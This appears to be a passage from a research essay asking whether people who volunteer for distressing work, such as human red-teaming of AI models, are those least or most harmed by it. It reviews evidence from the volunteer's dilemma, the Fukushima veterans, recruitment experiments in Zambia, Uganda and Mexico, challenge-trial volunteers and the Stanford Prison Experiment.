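In the volunteer's dilemma, which the sociologist Andreas Diekmann introduced in 1985, players decide whether to volunteer at the same time, so they can't consult each other or wait to see what others do. If at least one volunteers, everybody receives a benefit, and each volunteer bears her own loss. If nobody volunteers, they all get nothing.

Suppose two players each get a benefit of 100 if either volunteers, and volunteering costs one of them 20 and the other 60. In one equilibrium only the low-cost player volunteers, and in another only the high-cost player does. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each player volunteers with a probability that leaves the other indifferent between volunteering and holding back. The low-cost player gets 100 − 20 = 80 if she volunteers, and 100 times the probability that the high-cost player volunteers if she holds back,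 so she is indifferent when the high-cost player volunteers 80% of the time. The high-cost player gets only 40 if she volunteers, so she is indifferent when the low-cost player volunteers 40% of the time.

The player who would be hurt more by volunteering thus volunteers twice as often as the other, and 12% of the time neither player volunteers. This happens because the harm each player would suffer determines how often the *other* has to volunteer. In *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, Diekmann (1993) compares this to expecting the bystanders who cannot swim to rescue a drowning person while the swimmer looks on.

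Diekmann tested the prediction on students in Mannheim and analysed the answers of the 301 who had understood the payoffs. Those who played in pairs did roughly the opposite of what the mixed equilibrium predicts:

| Costs of the two players (benefit 100) | Low-cost player volunteers: predicted | Low-cost player volunteers: observed | High-cost player volunteers: predicted | High-cost player volunteers: observed |
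|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 50 | 50% | 67% | 60% | 45% |
| 10 and 50 | 50% | 95% | 90% | 19% |
| 20 and 80 | 20% | 84% | 80% | 7% |

In pairs whose costs were far apart, the low-cost player volunteered at least 84% of the time, and the high-cost player volunteered less often as the gap widened. Results for groups of five were less reassuring. When one player had a cost of 40 and the other four had a cost of 50, the low-cost player volunteered only 30% of the time and the others 56%. Diekmann suspected the 56% figure was a fluke, but a safety team is more like a group of five than a pair.

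Healy and Pate (2009), in *Asymmetry and Incomplete Information in an Experimental Volunteer's Dilemma*, found a more consistent pattern, in which players with lower costs volunteered more often. In their experiment, 144 students played 24 rounds with changing partners. Everyone in a group earned a dollar if at least one person volunteered, and volunteering cost a player either 20 or 60 cents. When a low-cost and a high-cost player were paired and could see both costs, the low-cost player volunteered 92% of the time and the high-cost player 16%. In mixed groups of six, the figures were 53% and 7%. Including the sessions where players could see only their own cost narrowed the gap in mixed pairs to 84% against 27%.

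These experiments are good evidence that people try to leave a costly job to whoever can do it at the lowest cost. However, every student knew her exact cost because the researchers had told her.

### Minding a risk less and being harmed less

Labour economists make a similar argument about dangerous jobs. Richard Thaler and Sherwin Rosen argued in 1976 that employers have to pay extra to fill risky jobs, and that the workers who accept them are those who need the least extra pay to put up with the danger. People who mind the risk more take safer jobs at lower wages.

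DeLeire and Levy (2004), in *Worker Sorting and the Risk of Death on the Job*, tested whether American workers sort themselves in this way. They could not observe how much each person minded danger, so they used family structure as a proxy and modelled how people's choice of occupation varied with its risks. Among both men and women, single parents avoided deadly occupations the most. Differences in the risk of death explained about a quarter of the tendency of men and women to work in different occupations. In an earlier version, *Gender, Occupation Choice and the Risk of Death at Work*, they suggest that single parents are the most averse to risk because they have the most to lose. Parenthood also affected married women's choices more than married men's.

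Sorting by what people have to lose is a kind of advantageous selection, since a death does more damage when it leaves children without their only parent. But it does not show that the job is physically safer for those who take it, because a childless roofer is no less likely to fall than a single mother on the same roof.

People can also mind a risk less for reasons that do not protect them from it. Suppose two applicants each have a 10% chance of six months' depression from a red-teaming contract. One would want $20,000 to accept that chance, and the other only $5,000 because she rarely thinks about her future. If the contract pays an extra $10,000, only the second applicant takes it. If she becomes depressed, she may suffer just as much as the first applicant would have. A recruiter who saw her accept calmly could easily assume she was resilient.

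Another reason people may choose a dangerous job is that they are unusually good at it. Timmins and co-authors point out that workers' particular talents can earn much more in some occupations than in others. Sometimes the skill that draws people to a job also reduces its danger, as it might for an experienced climber who repairs towers. Being good at inventing a trafficker's requests makes someone a better red-teamer, but it doesn't obviously make the requests less distressing.

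Insurance offers better evidence that taste and risk can be correlated. David Hemenway argued in 1990 that cautious people, such as careful drivers, can be both better insured and safer. In a 2006 study of American long-term care insurance, Amy Finkelstein and Kathleen McGarry found that people knew things about their own risk that insurers did not, and that those who expected to need care were more likely to buy cover. Yet buyers as a whole were no more likely than others to enter a nursing home, because cautious people also bought cover and were less likely to need it. In a hypothetical case where half the buyers had a 20% chance of needing care and half had a 10% chance, the buyers' average would be 15%, which might also be the average for everybody else.

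Insurers benefit when cautious people are both more likely to buy insurance and more careful to avoid harm. Dangerous work puts cautious people off, so if cautious testers are also the ones who take breaks and seek help early, the same link between caution and self-care would leave red-teaming to people who look after themselves less well. Selecting people by their taste for the work helps only if those who like it, or do not mind it, are also less easily harmed by it.

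### The Fukushima veterans

A group of Japanese pensioners came close to meeting that condition. In March 2011, a tsunami disabled the cooling systems of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant, and workers had to enter radioactive areas to bring the reactors under control. Yasuteru Yamada, a 72-year-old retired engineer, proposed that people over 60 replace the younger workers. More than 200 retired engineers and other professionals joined the Skilled Veterans Corps (BBC, *Japan pensioners volunteer to tackle nuclear crisis*). By April 2012 it had about 680 members, according to the ten-year history it published under its Japanese name, 福島原発行動隊 (2024).

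The World's *Japan's totally awesome old people* (2016) quotes Yamada's reasoning that cancer "could take 20 or 30 years or longer to develop". If it took 25 years, he would be 97 when it appeared, while a 30-year-old worker would be 55. He rejected comparisons with kamikaze pilots, saying the pilots had done no risk management.

The Skilled Veterans Corps's original proposal also said that people who might still have children should avoid radiation altogether, and that veteran technicians would show better judgment. It argued that the older generation had a duty to go first because they had accepted nuclear power and enjoyed the electricity. Guilt could in principle draw vulnerable people into hazardous work, but here the sense of duty was strongest among older people, whose age lowered their risk.

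The veterans' offer also differs from what Bilodeau and Slivinski expect in a university department. They predict that professors close to retirement will be less willing than junior colleagues to become head, because they have fewer years left to enjoy a well-run department. The Fukushima volunteers cared about a benefit that would go mostly to younger people, so having fewer years left reduced what they stood to lose without weakening their reason to act.

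The offer seemed to make progress at first. Five members inspected the plant on 12 July 2011, and in August the group proposed that its members measure radiation and clear rubble. They wanted at least the minimum wage, so that workers' accident insurance would cover them. But The Hindu reported that Goshi Hosono, an aide to the prime minister, had said the work did not yet require a "suicide corps". He later praised the volunteers but worried that people of their age would fall ill if they worked in full face masks.

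The plant's owner, TEPCO, eventually refused. According to 福島原発行動隊's *臨時社員総会で行動隊解散を決定* (2026) ("Extraordinary general meeting decides to dissolve the corps"), the head of its decommissioning business told a symposium that he could not accept elderly workers while he was in charge, because one of them might collapse on site. Some of the group's members said they would have given the same answer in his position. A former TEPCO employee recalls in the ten-year history that working in a full mask and protective clothing could make him ill even in his early thirties.

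The retirees measured radiation around evacuated homes, cut grass and helped at a vineyard in a nearby village, but they never worked on the accident itself. In January 2026, with their numbers and funds shrinking, they decided to dissolve the group at the end of the 2026 financial year. 福島原発行動隊's *行動隊解散についての討論集会報告* (2026) ("Report on the debate about dissolving the corps") records later objections from members and notes that dissolution requires a two-thirds vote.

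Yamada and TEPCO could both have been right about the dangers, because age made the volunteers less vulnerable to radiation but more vulnerable to heat and exhaustion. An AI safety recruit could likewise be well suited to one hazard of the job but not another. For example, they might be untroubled by violent text but unable to afford a legal dispute.

### Why psychological hazards are different

The veterans needed no special insight into themselves to work out roughly how old they would be in 25 years. An applicant for legally risky testing can also check some of what matters, such as whether she has savings or a lawyer, and whether she might lose a visa if prosecuted. But a person has no comparable fact from which to predict how she will feel after a month of playing an abuser.

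In the waiting game, when people know themselves poorly, the first to step forward is the person who expects the least harm, who may not be the person who would suffer the least. Suppose ten people who value the task equally wait for one another. They come from the population in the participation model, where the average harm is 10 with a standard deviation of 4. If they know themselves perfectly, the first to step forward suffers a harm of 3.8 on average. If the errors in their estimates of their own harm have a standard deviation of 3, as before, the volunteer expects 2.3 on average but suffers 5.1. If the errors have a standard deviation of 8, the volunteer suffers 7.2 on average.

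Random errors therefore weaken advantageous selection without reversing it. It would reverse only if vulnerable people underestimated their harm so much more than others that they expected to suffer less than resilient people. But random errors still lead the volunteer to underestimate her harm, and her average error grows with the number of people in the game, just as extra bidders make the winner's mistake larger in an auction. With errors of the original size, she underestimates her harm by an average of 1.0 when there are two people and 2.8 when there are ten.

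Delay makes these errors harder to correct. If the trouble starts months after the work does, a volunteer can't infer much from feeling fine in the first week. Delay can also change who volunteers. A person who would suffer a harm of 60 a year from now might give next year's suffering only half the weight of today's. She would then act as though the harm were 30 and volunteer before a more patient colleague who would suffer 40. Delay reduced the expected harm for Yamada because he would probably die of something else first, but a 28-year-old red-teamer will probably live to experience it in full.

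The remaining problem is pressure to appear tough. In the waiting game, people who would be harmed most by volunteering can protect themselves by staying silent, and the only drawback for them is the delay. In a real team, colleagues may notice who never volunteers. If everyone loses the same amount of respect by holding back, the pressure acts like a uniform pay rise and cannot make selection adverse. But if people already suspected of being fragile lose the most respect, they have the strongest reason to volunteer. A tester who has just returned from sick leave might volunteer for the worst transcripts to show that she has recovered. Little direct evidence shows how often this happens in AI safety teams, and the laboratory games could not have detected it because their players were anonymous or had no real partners.

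## Do career appeals and mission appeals attract different people?

In the participation model, a career appeal that everyone values equally cannot make recruits more vulnerable than the population, but a mission appeal could if vulnerable people value it most. Economists have tested such appeals on real applicants by randomly varying job adverts for health workers, civil servants and police officers. None of these experiments involved AI safety work.

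### The Zambian posters

In 2010, Zambia's government created a new job, the community health assistant, and planned to recruit two for each of 167 rural communities. The assistants would visit households, give first aid and refer people to clinics. Informal health workers, many of them unpaid, had previously done this work for charities and religious groups. The health ministry wanted more talented people but worried that offering a career would attract applicants with less sense of community. According to the American Economic Association's *Finding the best person for the job* (2020), the ministry took the question to two economists already doing research there, Oriana Bandiera and Nava Ashraf.

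*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) describes the experiment that followed. The researchers randomly divided 48 districts into two equal groups. In one group, the recruitment posters made a career appeal, inviting people to "gain skills and boost your career" and listing senior posts, such as nurse, that recruits could later reach. In the other, the posters made a mission appeal, with the question "Want to serve your community?" and text about preventing illness among family and neighbours. The entry requirements were the same, and neither poster mentioned pay.

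People who answered a career poster might later work harder because they were different kinds of people or because they hoped for promotion. To separate these explanations, the researchers made sure that all recruits heard about the career prospects after joining, and everyone trained together for a year. On arrival, each recruit divided 50 beans among cards that listed the job's benefits. Recruits from the districts with career posters put 16% of their beans on a good future career, compared with 12% for the others. Nearly two years later, the figures were 16% and 15%. Since both groups by then had similar expectations of the job, differences in their work should reflect selection.

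Another explanation is that recruits from the mission districts worked less because they were disappointed to find they had joined a career ladder. The gap between their work and that of the career recruits stayed about the same size over 18 months, so temporary disappointment is unlikely to explain it, but lasting disappointment would be hard to distinguish from selection.

### Why the ablest applicants might also be the most prosocial

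Ashraf and colleagues built a model in which people differ in ability *a* and in prosociality *s*, the value they place on helping others. A person who gets the job chooses her effort *e*, and her utility is

*U* = *sH*(*a*, *e*) − *d*(*e*) + *M*

where *H* is the health she produces, *d* is the cost of her effort and *M* stands for pay and career prospects. Her outside option, *V*(*a*), also rises with ability. It rises faster than *U* does, because a self-employed trader keeps whatever her talent earns, while a health assistant's pay does not depend on her performance. If *p* is her chance of getting the job and *c* is the cost of applying, she applies when *pU* − *c* > *V*(*a*).

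If we ignore effort, the cost of applying and the chance of rejection, and measure ability (*a*) by what a person could earn elsewhere, she applies if *s* + *M* > *a*, where *s* is her prosociality. Suppose *s* ranges from 0 to 40, unrelated to ability, and *M* is 40. Someone who could earn 60 elsewhere applies only if her prosociality is above 20, and someone who could earn 79 only if it is above 39. The most able applicants are therefore very prosocial, even though ability and prosociality are unrelated in the population.

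Suppose a career appeal raises *M* to 50. People who could earn 60 elsewhere now apply if their prosociality is above 10, so the average prosociality of these applicants falls from 30 to 25. The appeal also attracts people who could earn 89, and they too must have a prosociality above 39. An employer who hires only the ablest applicants therefore gets more ability without losing any prosociality, while one who hires at random gets recruits who are less prosocial on average than before.

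### What happened in Zambia

The posters drew 2,457 applications, and 1,585 eligible applicants came to an interview. At the interview, the researchers measured prosociality by asking applicants whether they expected to be living in the community in five to ten years, and by having them choose among pictures in which two circles, labelled "self" and "community", overlapped to different degrees.

| | Career posters | Mission posters |
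|---|---|---|
| Exam score, all interviewed | 24.8 | 23.3 |
| Exam score, those chosen | 27.2 | 25.6 |
| Aimed for a higher post, all interviewed | 25% | 19% |
| Aimed for a higher post, those chosen | 36% | 25% |
| Prosociality score, all interviewed | 2.34 | 2.51 |
| Prosociality score, those chosen | 2.55 | 2.55 |

The career posters attracted more capable and more ambitious people. Their average prosociality was about a quarter of a standard deviation lower, but a gap that size could easily be due to chance. There was no gap among the applicants with the best exam scores, as the model predicts. The local selection panels gave exam scores the most weight, so they mostly picked from that group.

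Recruits from the career districts made 29% more household visits over 18 months and organised nearly twice as many community meetings. In their areas, 30% more women gave birth at health centres, and the share of young children who were underweight was 25% lower, at about 16% instead of 21%. The estimate for underweight children is imprecise, but health practices and outcomes clearly improved overall. The two groups were equally likely to stay in the job. Exam scores, ambition and the other traits the researchers measured explained only 44% of the gap in visits, so a recruiter could not have got the same result by screening for those traits alone.

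Ashraf and colleagues expect similar results elsewhere if people know that the job does good, recruiters can judge ability, and more able people can earn more in other jobs. A software engineer applying to test models probably meets the last condition. The abuse survivor may not, because her own history makes her a perceptive tester, and few other employers would pay her for it. The model therefore gives no reason to expect that the best testers like her are also the most dedicated.

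### Uganda, where high pay put off dedicated applicants

A similar experiment in Uganda gave a less reassuring result. For *Financial Incentives as Signals* (2019), Deserranno worked with BRAC, a large development charity that was recruiting village women as part-time health promoters. The promoters received no salary but could sell soap, cooking oil and simple medicines at a profit. Their monthly earnings ranged from 7,000 shillings (about $2) to 200,000 (about $59).

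This range let Deserranno change what women expected to earn without deceiving them, as she explains in her thesis, *Essays in Development Economics* (2015). One leaflet said promoters earned "up to" 200,000 shillings, another said 30,000 on average, and a third said "at least" 7,000. She first showed the leaflets to 6,844 women and asked what they thought of the job. Of those who saw the highest figure, 47% thought promoters did the work mainly for money, compared with 40% of those who saw the lowest. The higher figure did not make the women expect longer hours or harder work.

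She then used the leaflets to recruit in 315 other villages. J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda* reports about three applicants per vacancy with the highest advertised earnings and two with the lowest. The highest earnings figure tripled the chance that a woman who had never volunteered in health would apply, but reduced the chance by 36% for a woman who had.

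In Uganda, unlike in Zambia, the gap in prosociality persisted among the people hired. When Deserranno let the recruits donate privately to a public health charity, those who had seen the highest figure gave 55% less than those who had seen the lowest. They were also 14 percentage points more likely to quit within two years. The more prosocial recruits stayed longer and did more of the work.

The figures on quitting are harder to interpret than the Zambian results. Women who had read "up to 200,000" usually earned far less than that, and disappointment alone could have made them leave. When Deserranno accounted for differences in prosociality, the gap in quitting shrank by 40%, so selection probably explains part of it. BRAC has since emphasized volunteering more and earnings less in its recruitment.

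### Mexico, where it did not

*Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) studied the recruitment of 350 community development agents for some of Mexico's poorest and most conflict-ridden municipalities. The government randomly assigned 106 recruitment sites to advertise a monthly wage of either 5,000 pesos (about $500) or 3,750 pesos. Across the sites, 2,254 people took the screening exam.

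The higher wage attracted people who had earned more in their last job and did better on a reasoning test. They also scored about a tenth of a standard deviation higher on a standard questionnaire about motivation for public service.

Dal Bó and colleagues explain this with a model much like the Zambian one. A person takes the job if the wage plus the value she places on public service exceeds what she could earn elsewhere. If motivation and earning power are unrelated, a higher wage attracts less motivated people. But more motivated people may also be able to earn more elsewhere. If their outside earnings rise faster than the value they place on public service, a low wage keeps the most motivated people out, and raising it attracts people with both more motivation and more earning power. The experiment could not show whether higher pay would reduce motivation among people who were equally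 able.

### Police postcards

Police work is closer to hazardous safety work, since it can involve danger and distress. *More Than Public Service* (Linos, 2018) tested recruitment postcards for the police in Chattanooga, Tennessee. The Behavioral Insights Team's *Behavioral Insights for Building the Police Force of Tomorrow* (2019) reports a sample of 21,991 registered voters aged 21 to 39. Some received no postcard, while others received one that stressed service, impact, the challenge of the job or its career benefits.

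Police recruitment postcards that asked "Are you ready to serve?" drew no more applications than sending no postcard. Postcards that stressed the challenge or a long-term career drew three times as many, and Linos found no loss in applicant quality. But when the Behavioral Insights Team asked 1,194 serving officers why they had joined, the top reason was the desire to help people in the community.

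Both findings could be true if people drawn to service apply anyway, so that a service postcard reaches few new people. A safety team that asked its members why they joined, and based its advert on their answers, could likewise appeal mainly to people who would have applied without it. The team also couldn't learn from those answers how the advert affected the mix of applicants, because its members are only the people who applied, got the job and stayed.

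A smaller experiment seems to point the other way. *Police Recruitment and Officer Quality* (Alston and Owens, 2026) cites a study by McLean and colleagues in which 241 people showed more interest in police adverts about community and service than in adverts with SWAT teams and thrilling challenges. But expressing interest in a job takes much less commitment than applying for it, and the study compared service with the excitement of fighting crime rather than with a career appeal.

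### Why the results differ

Deserranno's explanation is that the Ugandan women had little information about the job. BRAC was new to their villages and the job combined health visits with selling, so women could take high earnings as a sign that the job was mostly selling. In Zambia and Mexico, the employer was the government and the work included no commercial task. The middle leaflet in Uganda supports this explanation. It raised expected earnings only slightly, did not change what women thought the job was for, and did not significantly deter those who had volunteered before.

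If she is right, a career appeal is riskier for an unfamiliar job. Many people would not know what a red-teamer does, and a generous offer from an AI company might make them think the work is mainly selling a product. The company could prevent this by describing the tasks clearly. High pay can separately make people suspect danger, though the Ugandan women did not infer that the job was harder.

The employers also had different amounts of choice. Zambia's panels interviewed nearly five people per post and could choose the strongest candidates, among whom the two groups were equally prosocial. BRAC had only two or three applicants per vacancy. The women who applied had similar education and earning power, so BRAC could not rely on differences in their other job options to separate the dedicated applicants from the rest. A safety team with five good applicants per place can be selective, as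 Zambia's panels were, while a team that takes almost anyone willing gets whatever mix of people its advert attracts.

Some of the disagreement may come from how the researchers measured prosociality. Deserranno relied mainly on what women had done, such as volunteering or donating, whereas the Mexican result rests on what applicants said about their values. The Mexican evidence on past behaviour is mixed. The higher wage reduced the share of applicants who had done charity work in the past year by nearly 10 percentage points, from about 60% at the lower wage, but barely changed the share who had done volunteer work. In Zambia, the career pool was also less prosocial on average, though the estimate is imprecise. Overall, the evidence is consistent with more prominent rewards attracting modestly less dedicated applicants, which employers can offset if they have enough good people to choose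 from.

### Low pay as a filter for dedication

If high pay can put off dedicated people, low pay might be a cheap way to find them. In 2005, Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak argued that organisations with a mission need weaker financial incentives when their workers share it, because those workers make an effort anyway. Anthony Heyes argued the same year that nurses with a vocation will accept lower wages than other nurses, so raising pay can lower the average dedication of new recruits.

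People can also accept low pay for reasons other than the mission. Suppose four people consider a year of red-teaming. Each takes the job if the pay plus the value she places on the mission exceeds what she could earn elsewhere, and if the pay covers the living costs she cannot meet from savings. Figures are in thousands of dollars.

| Applicant | Could earn elsewhere | Value of the mission to her | Costs the pay must cover | Accepts 30? | Accepts 60? |
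|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated engineer with savings | 55 | 40 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Dedicated engineer with two children | 55 | 40 | 45 | No | Yes |
| Engineer indifferent to the mission | 55 | 0 | 25 | No | Yes |
| Graduate with no good offers | 20 | 0 | 15 | Yes | Yes |

Half the recruits are dedicated at either level of pay, one of two at the lower and two of four at the higher. The lower pay keeps out the indifferent engineer, as Heyes would predict, but also a dedicated engineer who lacks savings. It does not keep out the graduate, who cares nothing for the mission and would find it hardest to leave if the work began to harm her.

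The experiments support both sides. In Uganda, low expected pay selected for dedication. Deserranno found no sign that it also selected for wealth or poor alternatives, but her pool may have been too uniform to show it. In Mexico, the lower wage selected people with poorer alternatives. Compared with those at the higher wage, they had earned less before, fewer had any work experience (46%, about 17 percentage points lower), and they were no more motivated by public service.

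Recruiters have another reason to distrust this filter when the work is hazardous. If the rewards are small, the few who apply tend to be those who most underestimate the harm, and recruiters can easily mistake their optimism for dedication. But high pay can attract people who find the risks hard to investigate. Recruiters who want dedicated people who are free to leave would probably do better to pay a normal wage and assess dedication directly.

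### Did anyone measure vulnerability?

The researchers in Zambia, Uganda and Mexico reported no measure of applicants' trauma, mental health or ability to cope with distressing work, and the published results from Chattanooga concern who applied and how good they were. So we cannot tell from these experiments whether either kind of appeal attracts the people the work would harm most.

The closest measure comes from Mexico, where the exam included a test of neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious, tense or low. Applicants at the lower wage scored about a fifth of a standard deviation higher than those at the higher wage. Neurotic people tend to react more strongly to stress, so lower pay may attract more vulnerable recruits. But the study compared only the two groups of applicants, so it does not show whether either was more vulnerable than the general population.

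In Uganda, the leaflets made no difference to how risk-averse the applicants were. In Mexico, the government assigned successful applicants to municipalities at random. At the lower wage, each extra drug-related death per 1,000 inhabitants there cut the share who accepted the job by about 10 percentage points, compared with about 2 points at the higher wage. But this pattern disappeared once the researchers also accounted for distance and living standards, and willingness to work somewhere violent does not establish how well a person would cope there.

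As a rough calculation, suppose that a mission appeal makes applicants more prosocial by the quarter of a standard deviation seen in Zambia, and that prosociality and vulnerability have a correlation of 0.3, a figure chosen only for illustration. Average vulnerability would then rise by about 0.08 standard deviations, which would increase harm by about 0.3 in the participation model, where the population's average harm is 10. General goodwill is therefore unlikely to make a mission appeal very dangerous. An advert aimed at a particular injury, such as one that invites people to protect children from abuse, could have a much larger effect on who applies, but none of these experiments tested one.

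More evidence on risky jobs may come from an experiment that Alston and Owens registered in June 2026, with about 1,200 planned participants. It will compare people who prefer police adverts about fighting crime with those who prefer adverts about inclusion. Participants will also play a game in which they must decide quickly whether to shoot someone who may be armed. The game measures whether a recruit might endanger others, which is a different kind of unsuitability from being easily harmed.

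No published experiment appears to have compared career and mission appeals for AI safety work. A safety organisation could copy the Zambian design by randomising its adverts, giving all recruits the same information once they join, and measuring vulnerability before the work starts. Finding enough applicants would be difficult, because reliably detecting a difference of 0.08 standard deviations would take roughly 2,500 for each advert. Even the public red-teaming event at DEF CON in 2023 drew only a little over 2,000 people in total.

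## Who volunteers for dangerous or distressing work in other fields?

Until somebody runs such an experiment, the closest evidence comes from studies of people who volunteered for other dangerous or distressing roles, in medical trials, a mock prison, disaster relief and a civil rights campaign. Most of these studies measured why people volunteered rather than how badly the role might harm them, and people with admirable motives can still be easily harmed.

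### People who offered to be infected

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers, for instance to test a vaccine. In spring 2020, thousands of people told 1Day Sooner, a new group campaigning for such trials, that they were willing to catch COVID-19 in one. Some bioethicists feared that the trials would attract people who were reckless or too poor to refuse the money.

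*Characterizing altruistic motivation in potential volunteers for SARS-CoV-2 challenge trials* (Marsh, Magalhaes and colleagues, 2022) compared 1,911 would-be volunteers with 999 members of a commercial survey panel that roughly matched the American population. When the would-be volunteers picked their three main reasons from a list of ten, 96% included helping others and only 4% included payment.

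| | Would-be volunteers | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Had donated blood | 76% | 63% |
| On a bone marrow donor register | 36% | 15% |
| Income above the US median | 62% | 46% |
| Income below the US poverty line | 12% | 23% |
| Had health insurance | 88% | 88% |
| Had children | 29% | 50% |
| Male | 60% | 44% |
| Over 65 | 6% | 22% |

The volunteers were richer than the controls, which counts against the fear of exploitation. They did not seem reckless either. After adjusting for age, sex, income, education and country, Marsh and colleagues found that the volunteers were less willing than controls to gamble or risk their health, but more willing to take social risks such as challenging authority.

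Few of the volunteers were over 65, which lowered their risk of serious harm from COVID-19, but most were men, who died from the disease about 1.7 times as often as women. Volunteers in a challenge trial also spend a long time in isolation, but Marsh and colleagues reported no measure of mental health. The closest measure they reported was emotionality, a personality trait that includes fearfulness and anxiety, and the volunteers scored lower on it than the controls.

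On the other hand, 47% of the volunteers said a main reason for volunteering was that they felt helpless and saw it as a way to do something positive. This somewhat supports the conjecture that people who are anxious about a catastrophe gain more than others from a chance to act. But feeling helpless in the first months of a pandemic is not much evidence of mental illness.

The personality results are hard to trust because almost 10% of the controls said they had donated an organ while alive. That is far more than could be true, so some of them were probably clicking through the survey without reading it. Careless answers tend towards the middle of a scale, which would make the controls look more willing to gamble than they were, and the volunteers look cautious by comparison. The personality questionnaire also fitted the data poorly. The volunteers were more conscientious than the controls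 on average, but less conscientious once the other traits were held constant.

The survey's respondents had not yet fully volunteered, because no COVID-19 challenge trial was recruiting. They had not read a consent form, passed a medical examination or arranged to miss work. 1Day Sooner supplied the participants and its budget limited the size of the survey, so those who replied may also have been its keenest supporters.

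### Paid volunteers and the risks they see

Other medical trials draw people with very different motives. In *Participant Reflections on Their Experiences*, Wunderlich, Chang and colleagues (2023) surveyed 152 healthy people who had stayed at a Johns Hopkins research centre for early vaccine trials or challenge trials. Pay was the main reason for 68%, and 35% of that group relied on trials for a major part of their income. Of all those surveyed, 42% had an income below $18,500 a year.

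These people had a reason to stay in a trial that was going badly for them, but 32% had been selective enough to turn down at least one study. More than 90% were glad they had taken part. The share who thought their study "not at all risky" rose from 46% before it to 73% afterwards, although the survey took place after the trials, so the earlier figure depends on memory. People who had been seriously harmed by a trial might also have been harder to reach or less willing to answer.

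The participation model predicts that volunteers will tend to underestimate their own risk. Fisher, McManus and colleagues (2018) reported results consistent with this in *Healthy volunteers' perceptions of risk in US Phase I clinical trials*. Phase I trials are the first stage of testing a drug in people, usually healthy people who take part for money. The researchers interviewed 178 participants for about 70 minutes each and judged that 118 saw such trials as medium risk or higher, but that 97 of the 178 felt personally safe. Another 57 felt vulnerable, and 24 could not be classified.

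Of the 97 participants who felt safe, 62 also thought that trials in general carried a medium or high risk. Both beliefs could be right, because trials vary and a careful person could choose the safer ones, as most of the 62 said they did. Serious harm in Phase I trials is also rare. But 24 of the 97 talked as if their good health made them invincible, and 23 believed they could remove the danger themselves by, for example, eating well or flushing the drug out of their bodies. Most of those who felt vulnerable described similar precautions, so precautions alone do not explain why the others felt safe.

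Participants in their first year of trials were about twice as likely as more experienced ones to consider trials high risk (39% compared with 19%). People may have relaxed as they learned what trials were like. It is equally possible that the frightened ones quit, so the experienced participants Fisher and colleagues interviewed were the confident ones who had stayed.

Fisher and colleagues did not interview people who had decided against trials, so they could not tell whether volunteers were more optimistic than others. Le, Zauchenberger and colleagues (2026) offer a partial comparison in *Balancing altruism, risk and ethics*, because they questioned people before they had made any decision. Their 242 medical and public health students in Ho Chi Minh City had attended seminars and debates about challenge trials, which Vietnam has never held. Of these, 45% said they would be happy to take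 part and 39% that they would feel safe.

Of the Vietnamese students, 83% worried about physical side effects and 78% about effects on participants' mental health. In interviews, students said that the isolation could be harder for people with existing mental health conditions. They also set conditions for taking part, such as a treatment being available if the infection could not be controlled. One student would refuse a trial for mpox because the disease was too new, but would "definitely" join one for dengue. The people who signed up with 1Day Sooner, by contrast, offered to join trials for a disease that scientists had known about for only a few months.

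More than half of the students said they would ask their parents' permission, and some suggested they might not tell their parents at all if they expected an argument. A recruit who has hidden a role from her family cannot easily turn to them if the work distresses her. But the question was hypothetical. Le and colleagues did not measure the students' mental health, so it is unclear whether the willing students were more resilient than the rest.

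### The words "of prison life"

The best-known evidence that an advert for unpleasant work attracts unusual people comes from a later study of the Stanford Prison Experiment. In 1971, Philip Zimbardo and colleagues advertised for male students to join "a psychological study of prison life" and randomly assigned them to be guards or prisoners in a mock jail. Some guards became so cruel, and some prisoners so distressed, that the researchers ended the planned two-week experiment after six days. Zimbardo concluded that a bad situation can make good people do evil things.

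In *Let's Go Directly to Jail!*, which they later published as *Revisiting the Stanford prison experiment* (2007), Carnahan and McFarland asked whether the Stanford volunteers had been ordinary to begin with. They placed almost the same advert as the Stanford experiment in student newspapers at three universities in Kentucky and Tennessee, offering $70 a day. At three other universities, they ran the advert without the words "of prison life". They excluded 48 applicants who reported problems such as a history of mental illness, a criminal record or repeated fighting, in themselves or in some cases their families, which left 30 applicants for the prison study and 61 for the other.

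The applicants completed questionnaires on seven traits. The table gives their average answers on a scale from 1 to 5. The last column converts the reported test statistics into standard deviations, so its values are approximate.

| Trait | Prison advert | Plain advert | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression | 3.2 | 2.5 | 0.87 |
| Social dominance (wanting some groups to rank above others) | 2.6 | 2.0 | 0.72 |
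| Narcissism | 3.7 | 3.3 | 0.70 |
| Machiavellianism (readiness to manipulate people) | 3.0 | 2.7 | 0.56 |
| Authoritarianism | 2.7 | 2.4 | 0.39 |
| Empathy | 3.4 | 3.6 | −0.44 |
| Altruism | 2.4 | 2.6 | −0.43 |

The gap in aggression is large by the standards of psychology. The evidence on empathy, altruism and authoritarianism is much weaker. Carnahan and McFarland used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction, and these three results would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance in a two-sided test. The prison applicants were also far from extreme. When the researchers guessed from personality alone which advert each person had answered, they misclassified 14 of the 30 prison applicants as applicants for the plain study.

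To test whether the prison applicants had exaggerated their toughness to get the job, Carnahan and McFarland asked other students to fill in the questionnaires as if they were applying to one study or the other. The two groups of pretend applicants did not differ on any trait.

Carnahan and McFarland had matched the two sets of universities for total student numbers, but the prison advert drew only 18 suitable applicants from its original three universities, while the plain one drew 61. They found the other 12 prison applicants by running the advert again elsewhere. If scores followed bell curves of similar width, about four-fifths of the prison applicants were more aggressive than the typical applicant for the plain study. That is about 15 of the 18, compared with 30 of the 61. The prison advert therefore probably drew fewer aggressive people than the plain one, but raised their share by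 putting off nearly everybody else.

A candid advert for abusive role-play could have the same effect on a red team. It might deter people who would hate the work, which would protect them, but the remaining applicants could include a larger share who are comfortable with cruelty.

### Did selection cause the cruelty?

In 2009, Craig Haney and Zimbardo accused Carnahan and McFarland of "persistent dispositionalism", a habit of explaining behaviour by people's traits when the situation had caused it (McGreal, 2013, *The Forgotten Role of Individual Differences in the Stanford Prison Experiment*). They argued that their original precautions had already ruled out any explanation based on traits. The participants' personality scores had been in the normal range, had not differed between guards and prisoners, and had not predicted how individuals behaved in either role.

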